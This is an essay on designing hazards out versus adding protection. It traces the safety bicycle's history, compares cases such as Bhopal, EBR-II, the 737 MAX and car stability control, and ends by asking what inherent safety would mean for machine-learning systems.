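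In 1879 Lawson patented the Bicyclette, which was already close to the modern arrangement. A chain drove the rear wheel, so the driving wheel could be much smaller. The Rudge company made a few, and one attracted attention in 1880 at the Stanley Show, the trade's annual exhibition. But few people bought it, partly because the chain made it expensive. Some thought the low riding position was undignified, and others disliked the machine's complicated appearance or expected the long chain to waste their effort.

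In 1885, most makers were still working on front-wheel-drive designs. That year the cycling journalist Henry Sturmey catalogued 60 safety bicycles in a handbook. Seven drove the front wheel with levers, 44 drove it through gearing, and only nine had a chain to the rear wheel. A buyer reading the list would have had little reason to expect rear-wheel drive to replace the other designs.

### Starley's Rover

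John Kemp Starley, James Starley's nephew, showed the Rover at the Stanley Show of 1885. It had a 36-inch front wheel and a 30-inch rear wheel, with the rider between them. Starley later said he had wanted to put the rider at the right distance from the ground and in the right position for pedalling. He made the saddle adjustable in height and from front to back, and turned the handlebar ends back so the rider could press harder on the pedals. The geometry that prevented headers therefore also served other purposes.

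Rods connected the first Rover's handlebars to its front fork, and the steering was neither firm nor direct. Phillips saw a similar weakness in rear-driven safety bicycles as a class. Phillips called them "almost absolutely safe" but expected them to beat their competitors only once somebody had cured their sensitive and erratic steering. Designers had tried devices that held the front wheel straight, but these made balancing harder because they interfered with the small corrections that keep a cyclist upright.

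Phillips's solution was to connect the pedal axle to the handlebars, so that the rider could steer with the feet as on a high-wheeler. Later in 1885, Starley adopted a simpler one, a sloping front fork that brought the handlebars within the rider's reach without any rods. Steven Golder, Sturmey's editorial assistant, had ridden a newer machine of Lawson's with this kind of fork and urged Starley to copy it. In 1886, Starley gave the Rover two 30-inch wheels.

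### Was it safety that sold the bicycle?

The trade knew that the high-wheeler's danger put customers off. *Bicycling World*, an American magazine, admitted in the mid-1880s that forward falls had permanently injured many skilful riders and that fear of such falls kept many other people out of the sport. But safety alone does not explain why the Rover won, since buyers already had other ways to avoid forward falls.

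The tricycle was the most important of these. It needed no great skill and was much less likely to throw its rider forward, so it would have been hard to beat if buyers had cared only about safety. Queen Victoria bought two in 1881, and in the mid-1880s tricycles began to outnumber bicycles at the Stanley Show. Yet they cost more than bicycles and were two or three miles an hour slower. Most were also 36 to 39 inches (91 to 99 cm) wide, and some makers had to design folding frames to fit through doors. Guroff (2016), in *The Mechanical Horse*, adds that bad roads made tricycles impractical in the United States.

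The low bicycle kept the tricycle's main advantage but was also narrow and fast. Its price did not help it at first. A Rover cost £22, more than a high-wheeler but less than a typical tricycle. Herlihy puts the usual American price of an early safety bicycle at $150, about $50 more than a high-wheeler, but Guroff gives $150 to $300 for new high-wheelers, so the difference is uncertain. An average American worker earned about $12 a week, so either machine was a luxury.

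Weight probably mattered less than critics thought. The Rover was much heavier than a racing high-wheeler, which weighed 18 to 25 pounds, but not clearly heavier than one built for the road. Herlihy puts the first Rover at 45 pounds (20 kg) and calls it significantly heavier than a high-wheeler, but by Phillips's figures, a road high-wheeler with a 54-inch wheel weighed about 34 to 54 pounds. The Science Museum Group's *Rover 'Safety' Bicycle, 1885* lists a surviving Rover at 16.8 kg (37 pounds).

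Vibration was a more serious drawback, although accounts disagree. Phillips thought the rear-driven type almost free of vibration because the rider sat nearly halfway between the wheels. When one wheel rises 2 cm over a stone, a rider in the middle rises only about 1 cm. But small wheels on solid tyres also hit a stone more sharply, and both Herlihy and Guroff describe a harsh ride. Riders must have felt the problem, because builders fitted springs, and the English Whippet suspended most of its frame on them.

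### Racing results

The safety bicycle soon proved to be fast. In 1884 the professional George Smith rode a Kangaroo 100 miles in 7 hours and 11 minutes, beating the high-wheeler's record. A year later he rode the same distance on the improved Rover in 7 hours and 5 minutes. The two times differ by less than 1.5 per cent, which a change in the wind could explain. Still, Smith's rides were good publicity because they removed the suspicion that a long chain must waste the rider's strength.

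Herlihy argues that the Rover was fundamentally faster because its rider sat lower and met less air resistance. Starley does not seem to have planned this, and few people at the time recognised it. The extra speed may help explain why the new type was popular with racers as well as cautious riders, since racers would not have adopted a slower machine for its safety.

Some high-wheel riders did not want the protection. As late as 1889, *Bicycling World* said that many found the element of safety "rather distasteful" because risk added zest to the sport. The magazine predicted that the high-wheeler would never become obsolete, but the British high-wheel championships of 1892 had hardly any competitors, and the organisers abandoned them in 1893.

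### Pope's mistake

Albert Pope, the largest American bicycle manufacturer, toured English cycle factories in the summer of 1886 and saw many machines of the Rover type. He concluded that Americans had "nothing to learn from the Englishmen as to how to build a bicycle". His colleague George Day, who went with him, remarked that "every innovation is regarded as a trap". Pope had good commercial reasons to prefer the high-wheeler, since he had built his business on it and bought patents covering almost every part of its production.

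George Bidwell, a former Pope employee with a shop in New York, tried a Rover that same summer, disagreed, and never ordered another high-wheeler. In 1887 he imported Rudge's new low bicycles and made a large profit, because no leading American maker had one to sell when the season began. The Overman Wheel Company brought one out before the season ended. Pope, the most experienced firm in the American trade, recognised the better design only after its customers had started buying it from other companies, and brought out its own in 1888.

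### The new riders

Much of the new demand came from women. A few women had raced on high-wheelers, but the public regarded them as showgirls or worse, and long skirts made the machine almost impossible for other women to ride. Most women who cycled rode tricycles instead. In 1888 makers began to sell low bicycles with a dropped top tube, which left room for a skirt. Harriette Mills founded the first American women's bicycle club in Washington that spring, and it soon had about 50 members. One journal estimated that as many as 150 of the city's 500 or so female tricyclists had switched to bicycles.

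Herlihy thinks the first makers of Rover-type bicycles were hoping to sell to wealthy tricyclists who wanted something more sporting, and calls their failure to foresee the bicycle's appeal to women perhaps their greatest oversight. Strong demand from well-off women encouraged makers to produce more, and competition then brought prices down. By Guroff's figures, 300 American companies made 500,000 safety bicycles in 1895 at an average price of $75. That price was still more than six weeks' pay for an average worker.

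It is difficult to say how much of women's interest was due to the smaller risk of a header. The low seat also made the bicycle easier to mount, and the dropped frame made it possible to ride in a skirt. All these benefits came from the same change in layout, so sales figures cannot separate their effects. Women already had a fairly safe machine in the tricycle, and those who gave it up for the bicycle often spoke of freedom and exhilaration.

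### The pneumatic tyre

John Boyd Dunlop, a Scottish veterinary surgeon in Belfast, made air-filled tyres for his son's tricycle in 1888. They softened the ride and, by Herlihy's account, increased speed by about a third. At the Stanley Show of 1890, sceptics mocked the thick tyres as "steamrollers". That same year, R. J. Mecredy won four safety championships on them, and T. A. Edge rode 100 miles in 5 hours and 27 minutes. Edge's time was 23 per cent shorter than Smith's on the Rover, although the two rides are not a controlled comparison.

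The air-filled tyre removed the low bicycle's worst remaining disadvantage, its rougher ride. But it cannot explain the Rover's initial success, because British makers were changing over to the new type by 1886 and American buyers wanted it in 1887, a year before Dunlop's invention. Air-filled tyres completed a change that had begun with solid rubber ones. Guroff says that they reached the United States by 1890 and took a few more years to become standard there.

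### A social explanation and its critics

The best-known theory of the safety bicycle's success comes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Their paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) applies a rule from the sociology of science to machines. Under this rule, scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, and should not use a belief's truth to explain why people hold it. Similarly, a historian who follows Pinch and Bijker cannot explain the Rover's victory by saying that it worked better. People had to decide what counted as "working", and the historian has to explain how they came to agree.

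Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, summarises Pinch and Bijker's method as a study of variation and selection. Many machines of the 1880s could equally be called bicycles, and the historian asks how one became the standard while the others were abandoned. Pinch and Bijker look at the groups that had an interest in the machine. Wealthy young men used the high-wheeler for sport and valued its speed, but women and older men found it unsafe or inaccessible. By this account, the safety bicycle developed over nineteen years, from Lawson's Bicyclette in 1879 to 1898, when people took its main features for granted.

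*The Social Construction of Technology*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes how Pinch and Bijker use the air tyre to show how disagreement over a design ends. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not think they needed one, and other people thought the tyre was ugly and made the wheels slip sideways. Then racers discovered that it was fast, and it won general acceptance as a way to increase speed rather than reduce vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this kind of settlement "closure".

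Nick Clayton, a cycling historian who started the international conferences on the subject, disputed the history in Bijker's account in his paper for the 1999 conference, "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". Lessing and Ritchie introduce the paper in the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, as a criticism of Bijker's historical errors. Bijker and Pinch later replied in print, and the exchange covered both the bicycle's history and the value of the sociological approach. A wrong date or a misread source does not refute that approach, but the approach loses support if its most famous example is unreliable.

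The tyre story is fairly consistent with Herlihy's history, in which racing victories overcame the ridicule. But comfort also mattered. Makers were already selling sprung frames and cushioned tyres to reduce vibration when Dunlop's tyres arrived, and a contemporary American journalist praised Dunlop's tyres for opening up roads that people had thought unrideable.

*The Social Construction of Technology*, a 2002 journal article, makes another criticism of the approach, that it concentrates on the choices of individuals and groups and has taught us little about the influence of larger social structures. In the American bicycle trade, for example, Pope's patents and lawsuits gave him great influence over what his competitors could make and charge. American riders in 1886 could not choose an American-made Rover because none of the leading firms would sell them one.

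The social account is most useful for explaining why the low bicycle failed in 1879 but succeeded a few years later with much the same layout. The header was still a physical hazard. A high-wheeler tipped forward at the same deceleration whether its rider was a frightened beginner or a racer who enjoyed the danger. The groups differed in how much they minded this risk and what they would give up to avoid it.

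### Did injuries fall?

The safety bicycle's mechanics are a strong reason to expect fewer headers per rider at a given speed. It is harder to tell whether cyclists actually suffered fewer injuries. The number of riders grew enormously, so injuries per rider could have fallen while total injuries rose.

It is quite possible that each cyclist became much safer while doctors saw many more injured cyclists, because the number of riders grew so much. Pope estimated that about 12,000 adult bicycles were in use in the United States in the spring of 1882. Guroff gives an estimate of two million American cyclists by 1896. If we count one rider per bicycle, the number of riders grew about 167-fold, so total injuries would have risen unless the injury rate per rider fell by more than 99 per cent. High-wheeling continued to grow after 1882, but even if it had reached 100,000 riders, the rate would have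 had to fall by 95 per cent to keep total injuries from rising.

The medical evidence Guroff quotes is made up of warnings and individual cases. Doctors reported grazes and broken bones, and they worried about "scorchers", young riders who bent low over the handlebars and pedalled as fast as they could. The *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* mocked "the bicycle fool at full speed" and said such riders had fractured their skulls. Guroff concludes that the safety bicycle greatly reduced the risk of head injuries but did not remove it. That is plausible, but reports of this kind cannot show how large the reduction was.

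Reports of cycling injuries from the period may mislead. Cycling was new to most riders, and Guroff notes that people tended to blame it for almost anything bad that later happened to a new rider, including death. Some doctors also expected it to cause heart disease and other illnesses. A journal that printed more about cycling injuries in 1895 than in 1885 may have done so because there were more cyclists, because the public was interested, or because the danger had really changed.

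A fair comparison would need injury counts for each type of machine, divided by the number of riders or, better, by the distance they rode. The late 1880s would be the best period, since both types were then on the same roads. Hospital, police or insurance records might supply the counts, but researchers would still have to estimate how much people rode. Differences between the riders would complicate the comparison, because high-wheelers attracted athletic young men, many of whom liked taking risks, while the safety bicycle also attracted cautious people and beginners. Scorchers (reckless cyclists) may have offset part of the new protection by riding faster.

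Without such figures, we cannot tell whether the rate of injury fell, or by how much. The claim that the safety bicycle made headers less likely rests on its geometry and on the experience of people who rode both machines. For instance, a French reviewer who tested an early Rover reported that he could descend hills at great speed "without any danger". He also believed that no jolt could tip it forward, although a deep rut could still have thrown him.

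### Side-slip

The new bicycle could still fall sideways when its tyres lost their grip on a wet or muddy road. Cyclists called this side-slip, and R. P. Scott discussed it in an 1889 book on cycling. If the low bicycle slipped more often than the high-wheeler, its design had reduced one hazard but increased another.

A bicycle tyre slides in a bend when the sideways force needed to turn is greater than its grip. This happens when v²/(g × r) exceeds the friction coefficient, where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the radius of the bend. The formula does not include wheel size or rider height, so the safety bicycle's low riding position does not by itself affect when the tyre slides. With a coefficient of 0.3, plausible for a slippery road, both a high-wheeler and a safety bicycle would slide at 20 km/h in a bend with a radius of less than about 10.5 m.

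On a slippery road, a rider who braked too hard on the safety bicycle was more likely to skid than to pitch forward. The new geometry therefore shifted some of the risk from going over the handlebars to falling sideways. The fall was shorter, but the rider could still break a bone or land in front of a carriage.

The drive and the tyres also affected side-slip. Riders complained that the Kangaroo lurched sideways on slippery roads when they pushed hard on the pedals, and some claimed that the Rover lurched less because it drove the rear wheel and distributed the weight differently. Phillips recommended corrugated tyres, which held the road better than smooth ones. Later, some cyclists said the air tyre made side-slip worse. If they were right, that part of the problem came from the tyre, not the rider's position, and makers could deal with it by changing the tread.

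## Does designing a hazard out beat adding protection in other machines?

Moving the rider worked well for the bicycle, but one success does not show that engineers should always prefer redesign to added protection. Other machines are a harder test because their designers often had to keep the hazard or pay a lot to remove it.

### Bhopal's large store

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at Union Carbide India's pesticide plant in Bhopal. The tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure rose until a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons of MIC escaped over the surrounding homes while many people slept.

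Estimates of the death toll vary widely. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* gives about 2,000 deaths within a short period, and the National Research Council reports close to 3,800 immediate deaths. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates of more than 16,000.

The plant had several protective systems. Refrigeration was supposed to keep the MIC cold to slow any reaction. If the pressure rose anyway, a valve was meant to send the gas to a scrubber, a tower that neutralised it with caustic soda, and a flare was then meant to burn what was left (French Ministry for Sustainable Development, 2014). The plant also had water sprays to absorb escaping gas.

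None of these systems stopped the release. The plant had taken the refrigeration out of use, the scrubber was not ready to run, and the flare had been out of service for about three months. The water sprays reached only 10 metres, while the scrubber's stack was 30 metres high, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019). Even in working order, the scrubber would have been too small for so much gas.

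A different design could have made the protective systems much less important. The plant made MIC in one step and used it up in a later one. If it had made MIC only as fast as the next step consumed it, there would never have been 40 tons to release. Chemists could also make carbaryl, the plant's main pesticide, by combining the same ingredients in a different order, which produced no MIC. But that route still used phosgene, another poisonous gas, so it would have removed only one of the plant's hazards.

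Bhopal is strong evidence for storing less of a hazardous chemical, but weaker evidence against protective layers. A similar plant in Institute, West Virginia, had much better safety equipment and procedures and never had a comparable disaster, although a leak of another chemical there in 1985 put about 100 people in hospital. The National Research Council treats bad management as a root cause at Bhopal, where managers had cut staff, neglected maintenance and failed to act on problems that inspectors found. Better managers might have kept the layers working, but storing less of the chemical would have protected the town even under bad managers.

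### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three layers protect people from a dangerous event, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so only one event in a thousand gets through. This is the main attraction of layers, because three fairly unreliable devices can together give very good protection.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut or a decision to save money on maintenance. Each layer still fails one time in ten, so an engineer who tests the layers separately will notice no difference. But the shared cause alone now lets through one event in a hundred. If c is the probability of the shared cause, and q is the probability that a layer fails when that cause is absent, the probability that n layers all fail is

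c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

An extra layer reduces only the second term:

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Events that pass three layers | Events that pass four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 507 | 1 in 912 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, adding layers cannot reduce the chance of them all failing together below 1 in 100. Making the layers less alike is more useful, for example by giving them separate power supplies and different maintenance teams. At Bhopal, the refrigeration, scrubber and flare all depended on the same managers, so the three protections were less separate than they looked.

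### A reactor that shut itself down

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small power reactor in Idaho, cooled by liquid sodium. In a test on 3 April 1986, its operators disabled the emergency shutdown system, ran the reactor at full power and stopped the pumps that moved sodium through the core. In a second test that day, also from full power, they stopped the flow that carried heat away from the reactor.

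Planchon, Golden and colleagues report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that natural processes shut the reactor down both times. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the temperature rose briefly, then settled near its normal level within ten minutes. The operators did not have to intervene, and the reactor suffered no damage.

The main cause was thermal expansion. As the core heated up, its parts expanded and more neutrons escaped before they could split another atom, which slowed the chain reaction. The metal fuel also helped, and *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* attributes most of the effect to it. Fuel captures fewer neutrons as it cools, which tends to push the power back up. Metal conducts heat so well that EBR-II's fuel was only a little hotter than the sodium around it, so this effect was small.

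The operators had in effect run the removal test on a working reactor. They took away the add-on protection, and the reactor still did not overheat dangerously.

The tests covered a loss of cooling but not every kind of accident. Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* says that they simulated the failures behind the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the comparison with Chernobyl is misleading because that accident began with a runaway surge of power. Till's *The Integral Fast Reactor* contrasts it with the Idaho tests, which took place 23 days earlier. When water boiled in Chernobyl's core, the chain reaction sped up. Physical feedback works without sensors or operators, but it can worsen an accident as well as limit it.

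Sodium also has hazards that water does not, because it burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium leak caused a fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995, and the reactor did not run again for more than 14 years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low on the ground. For the 737 MAX, Boeing chose more efficient engines that were too large for the old position under the wing, so it mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose points steeply upward relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose further. As with the high-wheeler, the part that improved performance also forced an awkward geometry, and Boeing kept that geometry and added software.

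The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version could move the tail by only about 0.6 degrees and also needed a signal that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the need for the manoeuvring signal. MCAS then depended on a single sensor and could act repeatedly.

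On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. These included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and a repair shop's faulty calibration of the sensor. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed MCAS for the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. It also thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators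 blamed an electrical fault.

People still disagree about what MCAS was for. Boeing said it made the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Certification rules require that the pilot have to pull harder on the control column as the nose rises, and the new engines weakened this resistance at high angles of attack. Many journalists called MCAS an anti-stall system, and some critics called the aircraft unstable. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities said that MCAS might count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft behaved without it. European regulators later tested the MAX with MCAS off and reported that it was stable and had no tendency to pitch up.

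If the European regulators are right, the new engine position created a fairly small hazard and the protection against it created a much larger one. So the crashes are better evidence that a device with power over the controls can cause an accident when its information is wrong than that the engine position was deadly. Boeing left the engines where they were and revised MCAS, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. US regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

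### Stability control in cars

Cars provide the best evidence for added protection. Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is turning. If the car begins to skid, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course and can also reduce engine power.

The US road safety agency NHTSA estimated in 2011 that stability control reduced fatal crashes by 23 per cent for cars and 20 per cent for light trucks, a group that includes sport utility vehicles (SUVs), vans and pickups. For fatal crashes that began with a rollover, it estimated reductions of 56 per cent for cars and 74 per cent for light trucks. The US has required the system on all new cars and light trucks since September 2011.

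The geometry of the vehicle helps explain why light trucks gained most in rollovers. If t is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass, a rigid vehicle tips sideways when

a/g = t/(2h)

where a is its sideways acceleration. This is the same calculation as the bicycle's pitch-over threshold, turned through 90 degrees. NHTSA puts the ratio at about 1.3 to 1.5 for most cars and 1.0 to 1.3 for taller vehicles. Even the lower figures are above the grip of most roads, so vehicles usually skid before they tip. Most rollovers happen when a sliding vehicle hits something that trips it, such as a kerb or soft ground.

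A lower, wider SUV would be inherently safer against rollover, but many buyers want the height. Stability control prevents many of the skids that lead to rollovers, so it gave these buyers much of the benefit without changing the vehicle's shape. If the system stops working, the driver usually still has an ordinary car, which most people can drive safely in most conditions.

### Aircraft that are unstable on purpose

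Most aircraft are stable because their centre of gravity is ahead of the point where changes in lift act. If a gust raises the nose, the extra lift pushes it back down. But the same effect makes sharp turns harder. The tail also usually has to push downward to keep the aircraft level, which cancels some of the wing's lift.

The designers of the F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, gave up some of this stability to make the aircraft more agile and reduce drag. Computers make the constant small corrections that keep it under control. The X-29, an American research aircraft that flew from 1984 to 1992, was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it unaided. Its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second. It had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, so a fault in the digital system would not necessarily disable everything. Both X-29s survived the programme.

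Other unstable aircraft have had control problems. Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 while landing and again in 1993 during a display over Stockholm. In both cases, the pilot's corrections and the control system's response got out of step, and the aircraft's swings grew larger until the pilot lost control. Engineers then changed the control software and kept the unstable design.

These aircraft show a limit of the removal test. An unstable fighter cannot do its job without its computers, so under the test they are not an add-on. But the computers do not provide inherent safety, because they have to keep correcting the instability. An engineer therefore also has to ask whether the hazard itself has become smaller.

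### Risk transfer and cost

Substitution can lead to a series of new hazards. The chlorofluorocarbons that had made refrigerators safer damaged the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, the most common one warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too, and some of the replacements are flammable.

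Each time, the problem came from a hazard that the designers had overlooked or thought less important. Added devices can cause the same problem, as MCAS did.

Cost is a more specific objection, especially for existing plants. Some oil refineries make high-octane petrol with hydrogen fluoride (HF), a gas that can kill at 30 parts per million. Others have successfully used less dangerous catalysts, such as sulphuric acid. But estimates of the cost of modifying or replacing an existing HF unit range from $50 million to $900 million, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposal *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

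### Do US rules require safer designs?

The EPA's Risk Management Program covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. In 2017 the agency first required some of them to consider safer designs. It dropped this requirement in 2019, then brought back a stronger version in 2024.

Under the 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the program's strictest category must look for safer technologies and alternatives. Three groups of plants must do more:

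- plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the program covers
- refineries that use HF to make petrol
- plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis

Companies covered by the rule must assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and put at least one protective measure in place. That measure can be an inherently safer design, a passive measure such as a dike, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk as much as a passive one would. The rule therefore requires companies to consider inherent safety but not to choose it. They have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

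In February 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish nearly all of this. Only new processes would need a review of safer options, and companies would not have to adopt any of those options. The EPA argues that a review is most useful while engineers are still designing a process, and that the agency can use enforcement to order changes at badly run plants. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents the industry, welcomed the proposal. Environmental lawyers at Earthjustice oppose it.

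The change was still a proposal on 24 September 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. In its August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year and advised companies to follow the existing rules until then.

### Why the benefit is hard to measure

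The EPA's main argument is that the measures in the 2024 rule may cost more than they save. It estimates that they would cost about $169 million a year. Accidents at the affected plants caused an average of $278 million of damage a year from 2014 to 2023, so the measures would have to prevent about 60 per cent of the damage to cover their cost, or 75 per cent if the cost of the reviews is included. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that the measures would prevent even half of the damage.

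This calculation is reasonable for ordinary accidents but is of little use for judging the worst ones. A ten-year average includes a rare catastrophe only if one occurs in those ten years. The total also leaves out some kinds of harm that the EPA did not convert into money.

The EPA adds that existing rules work, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. But *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases which injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. The two figures cover different kinds of events, so both may be true.

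The EPA also says that the plants facing the strictest requirements have few accidents that affect people or property outside the site. These 662 plants had 91 such accidents in ten years. But that was 27 per cent of all such accidents in the program, from only about 6 per cent of its plants. This suggests that the 2024 rule targeted the right plants, though the figures cannot show whether its remedies would work.

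Places that already require companies to consider safer designs might provide better evidence. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in these places were no lower than the national rate. It later decided that New Jersey, one of its main examples, had too few accidents for a useful comparison, with only zero to two a year in the relevant industries. If a state averaged ten accidents a decade and safer designs cut that to five, the improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck, because about one decade in fifteen would have five or fewer accidents without any improvement.

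Counting accidents can also miss the benefit. A plant with a smaller tank may have just as many leaks as before, but the worst leak will be smaller. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare how much material each plant could release, how many people live nearby, and how often it has an accident.

### When does each approach do better?

The answer depends most on whether the machine needs the hazard to do its job. The Bhopal plant could have made pesticide without a large store of MIC, and the bicycle no longer needed a tall front wheel once it had a good chain. But a fighter jet gets some of its agility from its instability, and a car too slow to skid would be of little use. In those cases, engineers can reduce the hazard somewhat but must control the rest.

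A design is also easier to change before the machine is built. Replacing part of a refinery can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while car makers could add stability control to models they already produced. For existing equipment, an added layer may be the only improvement owners will pay for.

Added protection does better when engineers can see how often it works. Cars skid so often that researchers could measure the effect of stability control within a few years. A chemical plant may need its flare in an emergency only once in decades, so the flare can be out of service for months with no visible effect. Inherent safety has a clear advantage against such rare disasters because it does not depend on people maintaining equipment they hardly ever need.

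Finally, the choice depends on what happens when the protection fails. A car without stability control is still fairly safe, but a faulty MCAS could force an aircraft towards the ground. An added device is therefore a better choice if the machine remains manageable when the device fails and the device itself can do only limited harm. If its failure would be disastrous, engineers also need a safer basic design or a second protection that does not share its weaknesses. EBR-II had an emergency shutdown system for normal use and physical feedback that could prevent overheating if that system failed.

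## What would count as inherent safety in a learned system?

Starley fixed the Rover rider's position directly when he drew the frame, but the designer of a neural network controls its behaviour only indirectly. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The designer chooses the architecture (the general form of those calculations), the training data, and an objective that scores the results. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the score is good. A large language model has billions of parameters.

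In the simplest case, the score is an average error. Let h be the model, xᵢ one of m training examples, yᵢ the right answer for it, and L a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Training looks for the h that makes this as small as possible:

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Varshney points out that this average leaves out much of what matters for safety. L usually measures the distance between the model's answer and the right one, not the harm a mistake would do. The training data may also differ from the conditions in which people use the model. Where there are no training examples, the model's behaviour depends entirely on the form the designer chose for it.

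Suppose a driving model gets every picture with snow wrong and all others right, and that one training picture in 1,000 shows snow. Its average error in training is 0.1 per cent, which looks excellent, but its error rises to 20 per cent in a place where a fifth of the pictures show snow.

Dietterich (2025) warns in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that training doesn't guarantee a model will meet its safety requirements. Dietterich proposes measuring how far a network's output strays from a straight line between neighbouring training examples. This check on the finished model would catch some bad behaviour, but it wouldn't stop training from producing it.

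### What could play the part of the frame?

The closest equivalent is a physical limit on the machine that the model controls. A 20 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has about 22 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules. If the robot's motor cannot drive it any faster on level ground, no program can make it hit a pedestrian with the energy of a car. This is ordinary inherent safety, and it does not depend on anything the model has learned. But a physical limit does not make a chatbot safer, because a chatbot does harm through words.

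The architecture can also set limits that hold whatever training does. Suppose the last step of a steering controller calculates

steering angle = 10° × tanh(z)

where z is whatever number the rest of the network produces. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the controller can never ask for more than 10° in either direction. An engineer can be sure of this without looking at a single parameter. The limit applies only to the command, however, and a 10° turn that is harmless at walking pace could be deadly on a motorway. Stronger guarantees need a mathematical description of how the machine moves.

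Restricting a model's outputs can remove some hazards in the same way. A model that can only label photographs of moles "harmless" or "see a doctor" cannot write instructions for a weapon, though it can still label a cancerous mole "harmless".

Designers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Position* (2026), which argues for limiting what models can do separately from shaping what they prefer to do, includes this among its methods. The difficulties it names are that much knowledge has both good and bad uses and that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability. Leaving out a document makes the model less likely to learn what the document teaches, but the hazard remains if the model can work out the same information from other sources.

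The objective is the weakest candidate. A designer can add a penalty for harm, so that training minimises

average error + λ × rate of harmful outputs

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 10 and the model does harm in 1 per cent of cases, which adds 0.1 to its score. If a harmless version would have an average error 0.2 higher, training will prefer the harmful one. A larger λ would reverse that result, but the model still learns to trade harm against accuracy. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that an objective of this kind folds many dangerous situations into one number and can only make them less likely.

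*Science of Safe AI* (2025), which reports discussions from a workshop, considers whether safety should be a term in the objective, a constraint or an architectural choice. A constraint prevents training from trading safety for other goals, since training has to reject any model that breaks it. But if training checks the constraint only on the training examples, the model may still break it on other inputs.

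Finally, the designer can limit what the system can access. An assistant with no connection to a mail server can draft an email but cannot send one, however badly it behaves. This limit also does not depend on the parameters, although the owner may be tempted to connect the server later to make the assistant more useful.

The machine, the architecture and the system's access can rule out some outcomes whatever parameters training produces, whereas the data and the objective only influence which parameters it produces. A protection that holds for all parameters is much closer to the safety bicycle's frame than one that depends on the data or the objective.

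### Varshney's proposal of 2016

Varshney was concerned with a different hazard, a model's reliance on accidental patterns in its training data that disappear when people use the model elsewhere. Varshney proposed two forms of inherently safe design, requiring models that people can interpret or excluding features that do not cause the outcome. Either might reduce accuracy on data that resembles the training data.

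Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. The model may learn to use the mark, and will then do well at this hospital but badly at another. If people can interpret the model, a doctor may notice that the mark counts towards the diagnosis and ask for it to be cropped out.

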